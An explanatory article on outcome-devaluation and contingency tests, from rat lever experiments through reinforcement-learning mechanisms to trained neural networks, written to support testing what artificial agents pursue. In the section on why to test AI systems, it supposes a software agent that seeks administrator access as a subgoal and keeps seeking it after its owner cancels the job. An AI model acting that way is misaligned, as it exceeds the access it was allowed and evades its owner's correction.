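# Outcome devaluation and contingency tests for artificial agents

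## The animal experiments and what they were built to show

Psychologists who study animal learning use two laboratory tests, outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, to find out why an animal performs a learned action, such as pressing a lever for food. The animal may press because it expects food and wants it, or just because it is in front of a lever in a box where pressing has produced food before. An observer cannot tell which while the lever keeps delivering food the animal likes, so the experimenter changes one of those conditions. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the animal. In contingency degradation, the experimenter delivers food just as often when the animal doesn't press as when it does. Psychologists call the action goal-directed if the animal then stops pressing, and a habit if it continues. Researchers have since rebuilt both tests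 for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from the results.

The two explanations are much older than the tests. Edward Thorndike, an early behaviourist, held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what leads to what. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that an action should weaken when its outcome loses its appeal on Tolman's account, but not on Thorndike's.

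Tolman's side had some good evidence from mazes. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward learned the route to food faster, once food was added, than rats new to the maze. But Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, point out that an experimenter has little control over what a running rat sees, that navigation may rely on its own special mechanisms, and that animals may approach a place they associate with food whether or not approaching achieves anything. Experimenters therefore turned to levers, which require little navigation.

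### The devaluation experiment

Most later work follows the design in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food free, whether or not they pressed. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food, and the experimental group pressed it less than the control group did. This happened both when the two foods came on separate days and when they alternated within a session. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing depended on which food the rats had become averse to.

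The experiment has three phases. The first is training, in which the rat learns that pressing the lever produces a reward. The length of training matters because rats trained for a very long time often keep pressing after devaluation. Drummond and Niv give 4 daily sessions as an example of short training and 15 as an example of extensive training.

In the second phase, the experimenter makes the food unappealing to the rat away from the lever, usually by letting the rat eat some and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount that Adams and Dickinson did this with sucrose pellets, pairing them with illness several times. The rat must not press the lever during this phase. If it pressed, ate and fell ill, the illness could act as a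 punishment and weaken the pressing directly, so a later drop in pressing would not be evidence of what the rat expected from the lever. Keeping the illness separate from the pressing leaves any link between the box and the pressing as it was after training.

These experiments need a control group because illness might make a rat sluggish in general. Adams and Dickinson dealt with this by giving the control rats an aversion too. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a common alternative, in which control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on different days from each other. Both groups then have the same history of food and sickness, but only the experimental group has reason to connect them.

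Feeding the animal until it is full is a gentler way to devalue a food. In the rat study *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, each rat had an hour of free access to the food it had worked for on one day, and an hour of free access to ordinary laboratory chow on the other. A three-minute test on the lever, which no longer delivered food, immediately followed each meal. The chow controlled for fullness itself, which may reduce pressing whatever the rat has eaten. Satiety also wears off, so each rat can be tested in both conditions, which is harder with an aversion to a food.

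The third phase is the extinction test, in which the lever is back but pressing it produces nothing. Food is withheld because even a rat acting purely from habit would slow down if pressing still delivered the nasty pellet, since it would learn during the test that pressing now ends badly. With no food in the test, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever gives this pellet, and that this pellet is now bad.

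*Stimulus control of habits*, another study of rats, shows how much the choice of test can matter. Rats that had developed an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats in the extinction test. They still chose the lever that matched the stimulus in front of them, so they were not confused about the task. When the experimenters repeated the test and delivered pellets, the averse rats pressed clearly less than the controls. On the rewarded test alone, these rats would have looked goal-directed. The rewarded test is still worth running afterwards to check that the devaluation worked.

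During extinction, all the rats eventually press less because no reward comes, so the measure is always the difference in pressing between conditions rather than the decline itself.

On the standard reading, if the devalued group presses less than the control group, the action was goal-directed. If it presses as much, the action was a habit, even though, as Bouton notes, the rat would refuse the pellet if offered it. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) gives the human example of a driver who sets out for a new office but turns left at the crossroads towards the old one.

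Persistence is harder to interpret than this suggests, as early experiments with rats showed. Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, rats kept pressing for sucrose unless they had tasted it again before the test, apparently because they had to discover that it was now disgusting. Robert Rescorla then got a devaluation effect after one pairing without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how directly the action led to the food. In their earlier apparatus, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing the rat did before collecting the food.

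In one experiment, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence (pulling a chain and pressing a lever, in either order) to get sucrose. Half of them received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session, and the other half received it six hours later, a delay at which earlier work had found no devaluation. In the extinction test the next day, the immediate group did less of the second action than the delayed group but just as much of the first. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half then tasted sucrose again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again did less of the first action than the others but the same amount of the second.

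Drummond and Niv discuss a similar experiment, with hunger and satiety in place of illness, and suggest that the earlier action was habitual because planning that far ahead is demanding. The re-tasting result doesn't fit this explanation well, because tasting sucrose between training and test should not affect a pure habit, yet here it reduced the first action. Balleine and colleagues' explanation seems to fit their own data better. They propose that the first action depended on how good the rats had found the sucrose, and that the rats had no experience of it being bad until they tasted it again. An early action in a chain can therefore persist after the outcome it leads to has been devalued, even if the action is not a habit.

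### Two actions and two outcomes

A stronger version of the test gives each animal two actions with different outcomes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a form in which a rat presses a lever for food pellets and pulls a chain for a sucrose solution. The experimenter then devalues one outcome, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of pellets. During the test, the rat has access to both the lever and the chain, but neither delivers a reward. If the pellets were devalued, a goal-directed rat pulls the chain and neglects the lever.

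The rat is now its own control. Nausea, a full stomach or a dislike of the box would reduce both pressing and pulling. Only knowledge of which action brings which food can reduce one without the other, so a selective drop is stronger evidence of that knowledge than a general drop.

In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, a recent version of the experiment, half the rats had the pellets devalued and half the sucrose, in case one food was more attractive. Devaluation took five two-day cycles. Each rat received lithium chloride after one food and harmless saline after the other, so that both foods were followed by an injection. The last four cycles took place in the training chambers with the levers retracted, so the rats were given the food there but could not press for it.

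Having two outcomes also changes the behaviour under study. Rats that choose between two actions for two foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, so a result from this design may not apply to an animal with one lever and one food.

The learner must also have a reason to distinguish the two outcomes. Watson and colleagues criticize a popular human version of the test on this point. In that version, a picture of bananas might signal that pressing the right-hand key will earn a coconut. Every fruit is worth points during training, so a participant can do perfectly well by learning "bananas, press right" without ever registering the coconut. If that person keeps pressing after coconuts lose their value, the reason may be that they never learned about coconuts, rather than that habit took over. In Watson and colleagues' own task, only half of the outcomes are worth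 collecting in each training block, and which half changes from block to block, so participants have to pay attention to what they are collecting.

### Contingency degradation and the two-part criterion

Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. Contingency degradation leaves the food as good as ever and changes what the lever does. The rat first learns to press for pellets. Then the experimenter starts delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses, until they are as likely without a press as with one. Pressing still precedes some pellets, but it no longer makes any difference. A rat whose pressing depends on its effect will press less. (A harsher variant, the omission schedule, delivers food only if the rat refrains from pressing.)

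Both tests rest on a two-part definition of goal-directed action. As Dolan and Dayan put it, the action should reflect knowledge of how it relates to its consequences, and the animal should want the outcome when it chooses. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates the version by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who called the two parts the belief criterion and the desire criterion. "Belief" here means only that the animal's behaviour depends on a learned link from action to outcome, and "desire" means only that the behaviour depends on the outcome's current value to the animal.

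Roughly speaking, contingency degradation tests belief and devaluation tests desire, but a drop in pressing after devaluation requires both. A rat will keep pressing if it either has no idea where the pellets come from or has not noticed that they are now nasty. A selective drop in extinction is therefore good evidence that the rat has both the belief and the desire, whereas persistence shows that something is missing without showing what. Smith and Graybiel (2014) report in *Investigating habits* that researchers later required a habit to be insensitive to changes in the link between action and outcome, not only to changes in the outcome's worth. This helps, but a rat that has simply failed to take in either change would still pass as habitual on both counts.

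Experimenters can also raise an outcome's value. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a sodium solution while thirsty but not short of salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with sodium pressed more than the others, even in extinction. They had learned about the salt in training even though it was useless to them then. Sickness or lethargy would not easily explain the extra pressing.

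### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computing that studies how a system, called the agent, can learn from reward which actions to take. The agent's situation at a given moment is its state, and an action may move it to another state. A reward is a number that expresses how good an immediate result is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it takes the action.

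In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan drew the lever experiment as a small tree. At the start, the rat can press the lever or go to the food tray. Pressing the lever leads to a state in which food is waiting, and if the rat then goes to the tray, it eats and receives a reward of 1. Any other route ends without reward.

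A model-based agent stores this tree and chooses by working forward through it. Pressing the lever brings food to the tray, food in the tray leads to eating, and eating is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1. If eating becomes worth 0, the same calculation gives 0 for pressing, so the agent can tell it has no reason to press without trying the lever again.

A model-free agent stores only the results, which here are a 1 for pressing at the start and a 0 for going straight to the tray. It learns these numbers by trial and error. After each action it compares the value it had stored with what it actually got, counting both the immediate reward and the stored value of the state it reached, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the new figure:

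new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of next state − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience shifts the number. The stored number, called a cached value, contains no record of where the reward came from. If someone spoils the food while the agent is away from the lever, the value of pressing stays at 1, and only further experience of pressing and its results can lower it. This also explains why the extinction test withholds the food, since delivering the spoiled food would provide that experience.

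Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses both methods, with model-based control producing goal-directed action and model-free control producing habit. The proposal made the old distinction precise and brought it into reinforcement learning, where researchers could build both kinds of agent and run the rat's experiment on them. The two pairs of terms still differ in meaning, because "goal-directed" and "habit" describe how behaviour responds to a change, while "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent computes its choices. There are also other ways to compute a choice, including one Drummond and Niv mention, in which the agent recalls a single past episode that went well and repeats it.

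### Why anyone would test an AI system this way

The same puzzle arose in discussions of what AI systems want, if they want anything. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through possible continuations for a win and the other by looking up each position in a table of good moves. They play identically, yet only the first seems to be trying to win. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program, given the new rule, plays differently from the next move, while the table program goes on lining up three in a row.

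For trained agents, the question is most pressing about subgoals, the steps that matter only because they serve the end goal. The rat's lever press is already such a step, since its only use is to get food. Suppose a software agent is assigned to cut the cost of a web service and, as a step towards that, starts trying to get administrator access. The owner then cancels the job. The agent should stop if it sought access only for the job, but it may carry on if training has left it with a tendency to collect access whenever it is available.

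Good performance in training cannot show whether an agent seeks access only as a means of doing its job, since in training access nearly always helped with the job and reward followed both. The difference matters when someone tries to steer the agent by correcting its end goal. If its subgoals still depend on that goal, one correction changes them all. If some no longer do, the agent may keep asking for the password after its owner cancels the job.

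## What different decision mechanisms predict

Different decision mechanisms can produce the same result in a devaluation test. A rat that stops pressing a lever after the food pellet it earns is devalued may have planned ahead, or it may have used a stored prediction of what pressing leads to. A rat that keeps pressing may be following a cached value, repeating what it has always done, or finishing a routine it has already started.

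Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe an example with six states that separates several of these possibilities. An agent begins in state 1 or state 2. From 1 it moves to 3 and then to 5, where it receives 10. From 2 it moves to 4 and then to 6, where it receives 1. Once it has learned both paths, it prefers to begin in 1. The experimenter then makes one of two changes:

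- In reward revaluation, state 5 now pays 1 and state 6 pays 10. The paths stay the same.
- In transition revaluation, 5 and 6 pay what they always did, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5.

The agent learns about the change by starting from 3 and from 4, and never passes through 1 or 2 while it does so. Finally it chooses between 1 and 2. After either change, state 2 leads to 10 and state 1 leads to 1, so the agent ought to switch. (Most reinforcement learning algorithms count later rewards for slightly less than immediate ones. The paths here are so short that the arithmetic below leaves this out.)

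### Cached values

An agent with cached values uses temporal-difference learning, the update given earlier for the model-free rat. After each step, the agent moves the previous state's value part of the way towards the reward plus the new state's value. If the learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0, the first trip along 1-3-5 raises the value of state 3 to 5. State 1 stays at 0 because state 3 was still worth 0 when the agent arrived there. On the second trip, state 1 rises to 2.5 and state 3 to 7.5. Further trips spread the reward's value back in this way until states 1 and 3 are both worth about 10, and states 2 and 4 about 1.

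Now the agent relearns from the middle of the paths. After either change, the value of state 3 falls to 1 and the value of state 4 rises to 10. The update changes only the value of the state the agent has just left, so states 1 and 2 keep their old values of 10 and 1. The agent therefore chooses state 1 and fails both tests. Its stored values contradict each other, since state 1 is worth 10 but leads only to state 3, which is worth 1. The agent can't detect this because it has no record that state 1 leads to state 3.

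Two visits to each starting state would fix this. The first would bring both values to 5.5, and the second would lower state 1 to 3.25 and raise state 2 to 7.75. The experimenter therefore keeps the agent away from states 1 and 2 during relearning, so that this extra experience doesn't hide the failure.

### Planning with a model

A model-based agent stores an estimate of the reward in each state and an estimate of how likely each state is to follow another. It corrects both from experience:

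new reward estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

new probability of a next state = old probability + learning rate × (1 if that state came next, otherwise 0, − old probability)

To choose an action, it uses these estimates to calculate the value of a state. For each available action, it takes every state that might come next, adds that state's reward to the value of what follows, and multiplies the sum by the state's probability. It then adds up the results for each action, and the highest total is the value of the original state.

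After reward revaluation, the agent's model shows that the path from state 1 through 3 to 5 earns a reward of 1, and the path from 2 through 4 to 6 earns 10. After transition revaluation, the path from 1 leads through 3 to 6, worth 1, and the path from 2 leads through 4 to 5, worth 10. The agent chooses 2 in both tests and passes. It has never travelled the whole of either path created by the transition change, but it can join the old first half to the new second half.

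This flexibility takes a lot of computation. The standard method recalculates the value of every state in repeated rounds, and Carvalho and colleagues note that the work in each round grows with the square of the number of states. With ten times as many states, each round takes a hundred times as much work.

### The successor representation

The successor representation is a compromise. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. These predictions form a table, M. A separate list, w, holds the reward in each state. The value of a state is its row in M multiplied by the list, entry by entry, and added up:

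V = M × w

In training, the agent learns that from state 1 it will visit 3 once and 5 once, and will not visit 4 or 6. State 3 pays nothing and state 5 pays 10, so state 1 is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. By the same sum, state 2 is worth 1. The agent learns M with a version of the temporal-difference update in which visits to a state take the place of reward. For any future state x:

new M(state, x) = old M(state, x) + learning rate × (1 if the next state is x, otherwise 0, + M(next state, x) − old M(state, x))

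Reward revaluation changes only w. The entry for state 5 becomes 1 and the entry for state 6 becomes 10. Since the row for state 1 still points to state 5, the value of state 1 is now 1, and the value of state 2 is now 10. The agent chooses state 2 without revisiting either starting state.

In transition revaluation, w stays the same and M has to change. Relearning from state 3 corrects M's row for state 3, which now points to state 6. The row for state 1 still points to state 5, because the agent has made no transitions from state 1 since the change. The agent therefore still values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, and makes the wrong choice. M combines many single steps into one long-range prediction and doesn't store them separately, so the agent can't update just one step.

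This agent can fail to adjust even to a change in reward, because M describes where it goes under its present policy. If it has learned to avoid a state, it predicts almost no visits there. A new reward of 100 in that state then adds almost nothing to the agent's value estimates, because the agent multiplies the reward by a prediction close to 0.

### Habits built by repetition

All three agents described so far pick whatever promises the most reward. A value-free habit contains no estimate of reward. It is just a tendency to do in a given situation what the agent has usually done there:

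new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 if the agent took the action, otherwise 0, − old strength)

The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the agent did and how strongly its past behaviour predicted it. Suppose the agent began in state 1 on nine trips out of ten because some other process steered it to the better path. The strengths of choosing 1 and 2 then settle near 0.9 and 0.1. The agent never makes this choice during revaluation, so the strengths don't change. It chooses 1 and fails both tests, as the agent with cached values did.

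An agent with cached values and an agent driven by habit behave the same way in the six-state test, but a change to the training can distinguish them. If the experimenter forces the agent to begin in state 2 on nine trips out of ten, the cached values still favour state 1, by 10 to 1, while the habit favours state 2. After the test, an agent with cached values that keeps choosing state 1 will lower that state's value each time the path yields only 1, but a habit grows stronger with every repetition, however poor the result. A purely repetitive agent would entrench whatever it happened to do first, so some other process has to find the good action before it can become a habit.

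### Action chunks

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that a practised agent joins several actions into a chunk, which it then selects and runs as if it were one action. A planner still does the selecting, but it considers only where the whole chunk leads. In a simple version, it updates its prediction only after running the entire chunk:

new probability of an end state = old probability + learning rate × (1 if the chunk ended there, otherwise 0, − old probability)

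The planner then multiplies the probability of each end state by that state's current value. Suppose the agent must press a key to leave each state, and has formed one chunk from state 1 to state 5 and another from state 2 to state 6. After reward revaluation, the planner assigns a lower value to the end of the first chunk and chooses the second. After transition revaluation, it wrongly chooses the first chunk, because the link that changed lies inside that chunk. The successor representation produces the same pattern for a different reason.

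The prediction depends on where the chunk ends. If the agent's routine continues past the reward, for instance by collecting it and returning to the start, the reward falls inside the chunk and the agent fails both tests. Dezfouli and colleagues explain the overtrained rat's behavior this way. In a lever experiment, the rat presses, goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to press again. If "go to the tray, then press" becomes a chunk, the pellet falls inside it, and devaluing the pellet doesn't change the chunk's value.

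Chunks also produce a kind of error that the other mechanisms don't. Dezfouli and colleagues cite the case of a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons for a reward, and kept pressing to the end of the series even when the reward arrived partway through. An agent that chooses afresh in each state would have no reason to do this.

### Contingency degradation and omission

In contingency degradation and under an omission schedule, the agent normally keeps acting under the new arrangement, so it gains new experience of the action and even a cached value eventually changes. For example, an agent might store values of 1 for pressing a lever and 0 for waiting. Once food comes just as often without a press, the value of waiting rises until it equals the value of pressing. Under omission, the value of pressing also falls towards 0.

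Psychologists nevertheless often treat persistence in these tests as a mark of habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, attribute insensitivity to contingency degradation to cached values that have settled over long training and don't respond to sudden changes. So the prediction for agents that learn from outcomes is about how quickly their behaviour changes. The repetition rule is different because it doesn't include food.

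| Mechanism | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Contingency degradation | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Fails: chooses 1 | Fails: chooses 1 | Preference for pressing fades with experience | Pressing stops after enough unrewarded presses |
| Planning with a model | Passes: chooses 2 | Passes: chooses 2 | Preference goes once the model includes the free food | Pressing stops once the model includes the new rule |
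| Successor representation | Passes: chooses 2 | Fails: chooses 1 | Preference fades as the agent relearns where pressing and waiting lead | Pressing stops after the same relearning |
| Repetition | Fails: chooses 1 | Fails: chooses 1 | Pressing continues | Pressing continues unless another process prevents it |
| Action chunks | Passes if the chunk ends at the payoff, fails if it runs past it | Fails: chooses 1 | Pressing continues until the agent revalues the chunk or breaks it up | Pressing continues until the agent revalues the chunk or breaks it up |

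The column for reward revaluation corresponds to the devaluation experiments in rats. An animal with a successor representation would also pass those tests, as Carvalho and colleagues point out. Sensitivity to devaluation rules out a choice based only on cached values or repetition, but it doesn't establish that the animal planned.

### The six-state test in people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used the six-state design to test which of these mechanisms people rely on. Participants first learned two sequences of stimuli, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then relearned the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the transitions swapped, and chose between the two starting stimuli.

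*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) recounts that researchers traditionally took success in either condition as a sign of model-based control. Comparing performance between the two conditions is more informative. A planner does equally well in both and an agent with cached values does equally badly, so any blend of these mechanisms should also score the same in both, whereas the successor representation predicts a difference between the two scores.

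Momennejad and colleagues found that participants adjusted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but did significantly better after reward revaluation. The adjustment to transition changes is evidence against a pure successor representation, and the difference in performance is evidence against pure planning. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture of the two.

Another possible explanation was that people only plan, but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which participants' own choices determined the path. People who choose well seldom visit unrewarding states, so a successor representation would give those states little or no weight. The researchers then made such states valuable. Only rewards had changed, so a planner who learns rewards quickly should have done well. But participants did about as poorly as after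 transition revaluation, and significantly worse than after ordinary reward revaluation. A stored prediction that omits the neglected states explains this result, but a difference in learning rates does not.

It is less clear that planning explains the participants' partial success with changed transitions. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that people simulate experience offline, going over the paths in their heads between phases. Carvalho and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the learner also records which of its predictions tend to vary together. States 1 and 3 occurred one after the other in training, so the learner links their predictions. When the prediction for state 3 changes, the learner shifts the prediction for state 1 in the same direction, although state 1 is absent. This would at least partly correct the choice without simulating a path. If they are right,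 even success after transition revaluation does not prove that an agent plans.

### Whether habits store values

Each mechanism in the table that fails both tests has had supporters as an account of habit. Daw and colleagues, who identified habit with cached values, proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain the cached and planned estimates are and follows the more certain one. Planned estimates are more certain early in training, because a single new experience affects every value that depends on it, while reward information spreads back to the cached values of earlier actions only gradually. After long training the cached values have settled, but planning still introduces some error at every step of the search. Control therefore passes to the cached values, especially for actions several steps away from the reward.

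Keramati and colleagues keep the same two systems but choose between them based on how long planning takes rather than how certain each system is. Their agent plans only when better information is likely to be worth more than the rewards it could collect during that time.

Daw and colleagues cite studies of brain lesions in rats as support for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after training that makes healthy rats insensitive. Damage to the prelimbic cortex has the opposite effect, making moderately trained rats insensitive. This is good evidence that two systems exist and that either can take over from the other. It is much weaker evidence about what the insensitive system stores, since a habit built by repetition would also survive devaluation.

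Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue that a habit need not involve stored values. They revive an older view that people and animals form habits by repeating actions, whether or not the actions brought a reward. An agent with cached values, by contrast, still tries to choose the best action but relies on old estimates of value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), an editorial on the habit and model-free control traditions, notes that both hold that past rewards drive a habit and present goals do not. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig also drop the direct role of past rewards. In their account, reward matters because it leads an agent to repeat some actions more than others.

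To separate the two views, an experiment must vary how often people make a choice independently of how much reward it brings. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) did this with two new tasks. People who had made a choice more often in training showed a stronger habit for it at test, as the repetition account predicts. This form of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit. The result supports a value-free habit in people, but it also suggests that researchers have been using "habit" for more than one thing.

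*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also found that people were biased towards repeating earlier behaviour, and that this bias did not depend directly on past rewards. Goals influenced their choices less as repetition went on. The paper treats this bias as distinct from the stimulus-response associations that devaluation experiments usually find, so it leaves open whether repetition explains the overtrained rat's behaviour. It also notes that repeating a sequence of actions keeps a policy simple while giving up little reward, which is a reason to repeat it other than habit.

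*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence from animals. Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the reward prediction error used to learn cached values. The researchers trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones, and recorded dopamine in the striatum. Dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error in the ventral striatum, but in the tail of the striatum it accompanied movement and became weaker as the mice learned which movement followed which sound.

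The repetition rule predicts this decline, because an action prediction error shrinks as the action becomes more predictable. Other observations also fit the rule. The signal was smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound on the previous trial, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. Stimulating dopamine in this region as mice chose made them more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not have this effect.

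Greenstreet and colleagues' modelling and experiments indicate that action prediction errors alone can't teach an animal to seek reward, so they don't conclude that the brain does without values. They suggest that the animal learns which action is good through reward prediction errors, and that action prediction errors then stabilize that action. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that activity in the ventral tegmental area, a main source of dopamine, creates representations of value in the neurons that receive its dopamine.

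Value-free learning can support more than habit. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues before those cues were linked to reward. Such learning could supply a model or a successor representation, both of which make an agent more flexible.

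Dezfouli and colleagues object to cached values on different grounds. In their experiment with 15 people, each of 270 trials began with a choice between two actions. Each action usually led to its own slot machine, but led to the other one on about 30 per cent of trials. The participant then chose one of the machine's two arms. Knowing the better arm on one machine generally didn't help identify the better arm on the other, so participants should have waited to see which machine came up before choosing an arm.

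After a rewarded trial, participants who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even when a different machine had appeared. They did not do so when their first choice had changed, so they had not simply come to like a particular arm. They seem to have selected both actions together, as a chunk. An agent using cached values would not show this pattern, because it would look up the value of each arm on the machine in front of it. The participants' first choices were only partly sensitive to the current worth of the machines, as one would expect if they sometimes chose single actions and sometimes chunks.

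A second experiment tested chunks in 20 rats that had each earned about 450 sucrose deliveries by pressing a lever. Half then acquired an aversion to sucrose. In the first five minutes of a ten-minute extinction test, the averse rats pressed as much as the others, but in the last five minutes they pressed significantly less. The same rats therefore count as habitual or goal-directed depending on which half of the test one scores. Dezfouli and colleagues had predicted this change, reasoning that speed is worth less when no rewards are coming, so the rats would break up their chunks and go back to considering single actions. They acknowledge that the absence of food might also have made the situation seem new or unstable to the rats.

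The evidence for a repetition effect that doesn't depend directly on reward seems strong in both people and mice, and the evidence for chunks in the two-stage task is hard to explain in other ways. Neither rules out cached values as a further contributor. But the findings do undermine the inference from "the animal kept pressing" to "the animal used a cached value", which relies on one model of habit.

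### Networks trained by policy gradient

The dispute bears on artificial agents because many of them learn a policy without choosing from values. In policy gradient training, a neural network turns the current situation into a probability for each action. After the agent acts, the training algorithm makes the chosen action more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse. In the simplest case, with one adjustable preference for each action in each state, the update is:

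change in preference = learning rate × (total reward − expected reward) × (1 if the agent took the action, otherwise 0, − probability of the action)

The last bracket is an action prediction error, the same quantity that drives a value-free habit. Policy gradient training multiplies this error by how good the result was. If the multiplier is fixed at 1, the rule strengthens whatever action appears in the training data, as in imitation learning. A network trained by policy gradient is between the two accounts of habit, because reward determines which action tendencies grow, but the policy may contain only those tendencies and no action values.

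Many such systems include values in a separate component. In an actor-critic design, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values to guide the actor's training. Bornstein and Daw (2011), in *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia*, relate this division to the upper and lower parts of the striatum. In the six-state example, relearning from states 3 and 4 would give the critic correct values for both. The actor would still choose 1, because nothing has adjusted its preferences at the start. A researcher who found accurate values in the critic could easily conclude that the agent had registered the change, even though the actor's preferences had not changed.

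In the repetition account, how quickly a preference changes also depends on how firmly the policy has settled. When the network chooses an action with probability 0.5, the last bracket is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01, so a disappointing result changes the preference one-fiftieth as much. The network also tries the alternative only once in a hundred choices. An action that training has made nearly certain can therefore persist for a long time even when the agent experiences the bad outcome directly. Cached values don't have this problem, because a large disappointment produces a large correction however often the agent has chosen the action before.

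If chunks are the better account, researchers should examine what the network does midway through a task. A network that outputs several actions at once, or that carries a memory from one step to the next, could start a series of actions and finish it even after the outcome that justified it has changed. Changing the outcome midway through the task could reveal this, whereas changing it before the agent begins might not.

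Such a network could still pass the six-state test. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) gives the usual view that model-free methods have to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change. That holds for a policy with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, many states share the same weights, so relearning from 3 and 4 may also alter the choice between 1 and 2, for better or worse. A network trained on many versions of the task, with the current rewards in its input, could also learn to work out the right choice from that input. Its behaviour after a change in reward could then look like planning, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free.

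## How a trained network learns that an outcome has lost its value

A rat learns that its food has lost its value by eating it, but a trained neural network has no such experience unless the experimenter arranges one. After training, developers usually freeze (stop adjusting) a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The experimenter can then convey the devaluation through what the network observes and remembers, through a goal input, or by training the weights further, and this choice largely determines what the test can show.

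### A frozen policy that sees only the current state

Suppose a frozen network performs the six-state task, and its only input is its current state. Reward revaluation changes the reward in state 5, but it doesn't change the network's input when it chooses where to begin. With the same input and the same weights, the network produces the same action probabilities. This is true whatever the network computes internally, so if it plans, it still uses the old reward.

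*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example of the same limitation. An agent must take one action in one state and a different action in the next, but the two states look identical. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches its goal. A policy that picks actions at random eventually reaches it, but randomness wouldn't help in a devaluation test because the action probabilities would be the same before and after the outcome lost its value.

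A network that has received no information about the devaluation will keep acting as before, whether it learned a pure habit or learned to pursue the outcome, so its persistence is not evidence about its goals. Before interpreting any result, the experimenter has to confirm that something in the network's input, memory or weights differs between the devalued condition and the control.

### Observations and memory

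The most natural remedy is to let the network observe the change and store it in memory. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new observation, which often includes its last action and reward. A language model uses its context this way, which is the text it has received and produced so far. In both cases, the new information changes the network's internal activity but not its weights.

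The experimenter first lets the agent encounter the devalued outcome away from the original choice, or gives it a message about the outcome. The agent then faces the choice again, with its memory intact and no outcomes delivered. A control agent gets equivalent information about an outcome that the action doesn't produce.

An agent that keeps pursuing a devalued outcome may have lost the information about the devaluation over the intervening steps, or it may never have learned to use that kind of information. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of the second problem in agents that navigated mazes. Some agents were trained on episodes with five successive goals in the same maze, so what they saw on the way to one goal could help them reach the next. Others had only one goal per episode. When given records of relevant past episodes, the agents with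 five-goal training could make some use of them to find objects that had never been goals. The agents with single-goal training did well on familiar goals but failed to find these objects. A network trained on outcomes whose value never changed might likewise ignore a devaluation that is still in its memory, because it has had no practice using such information.

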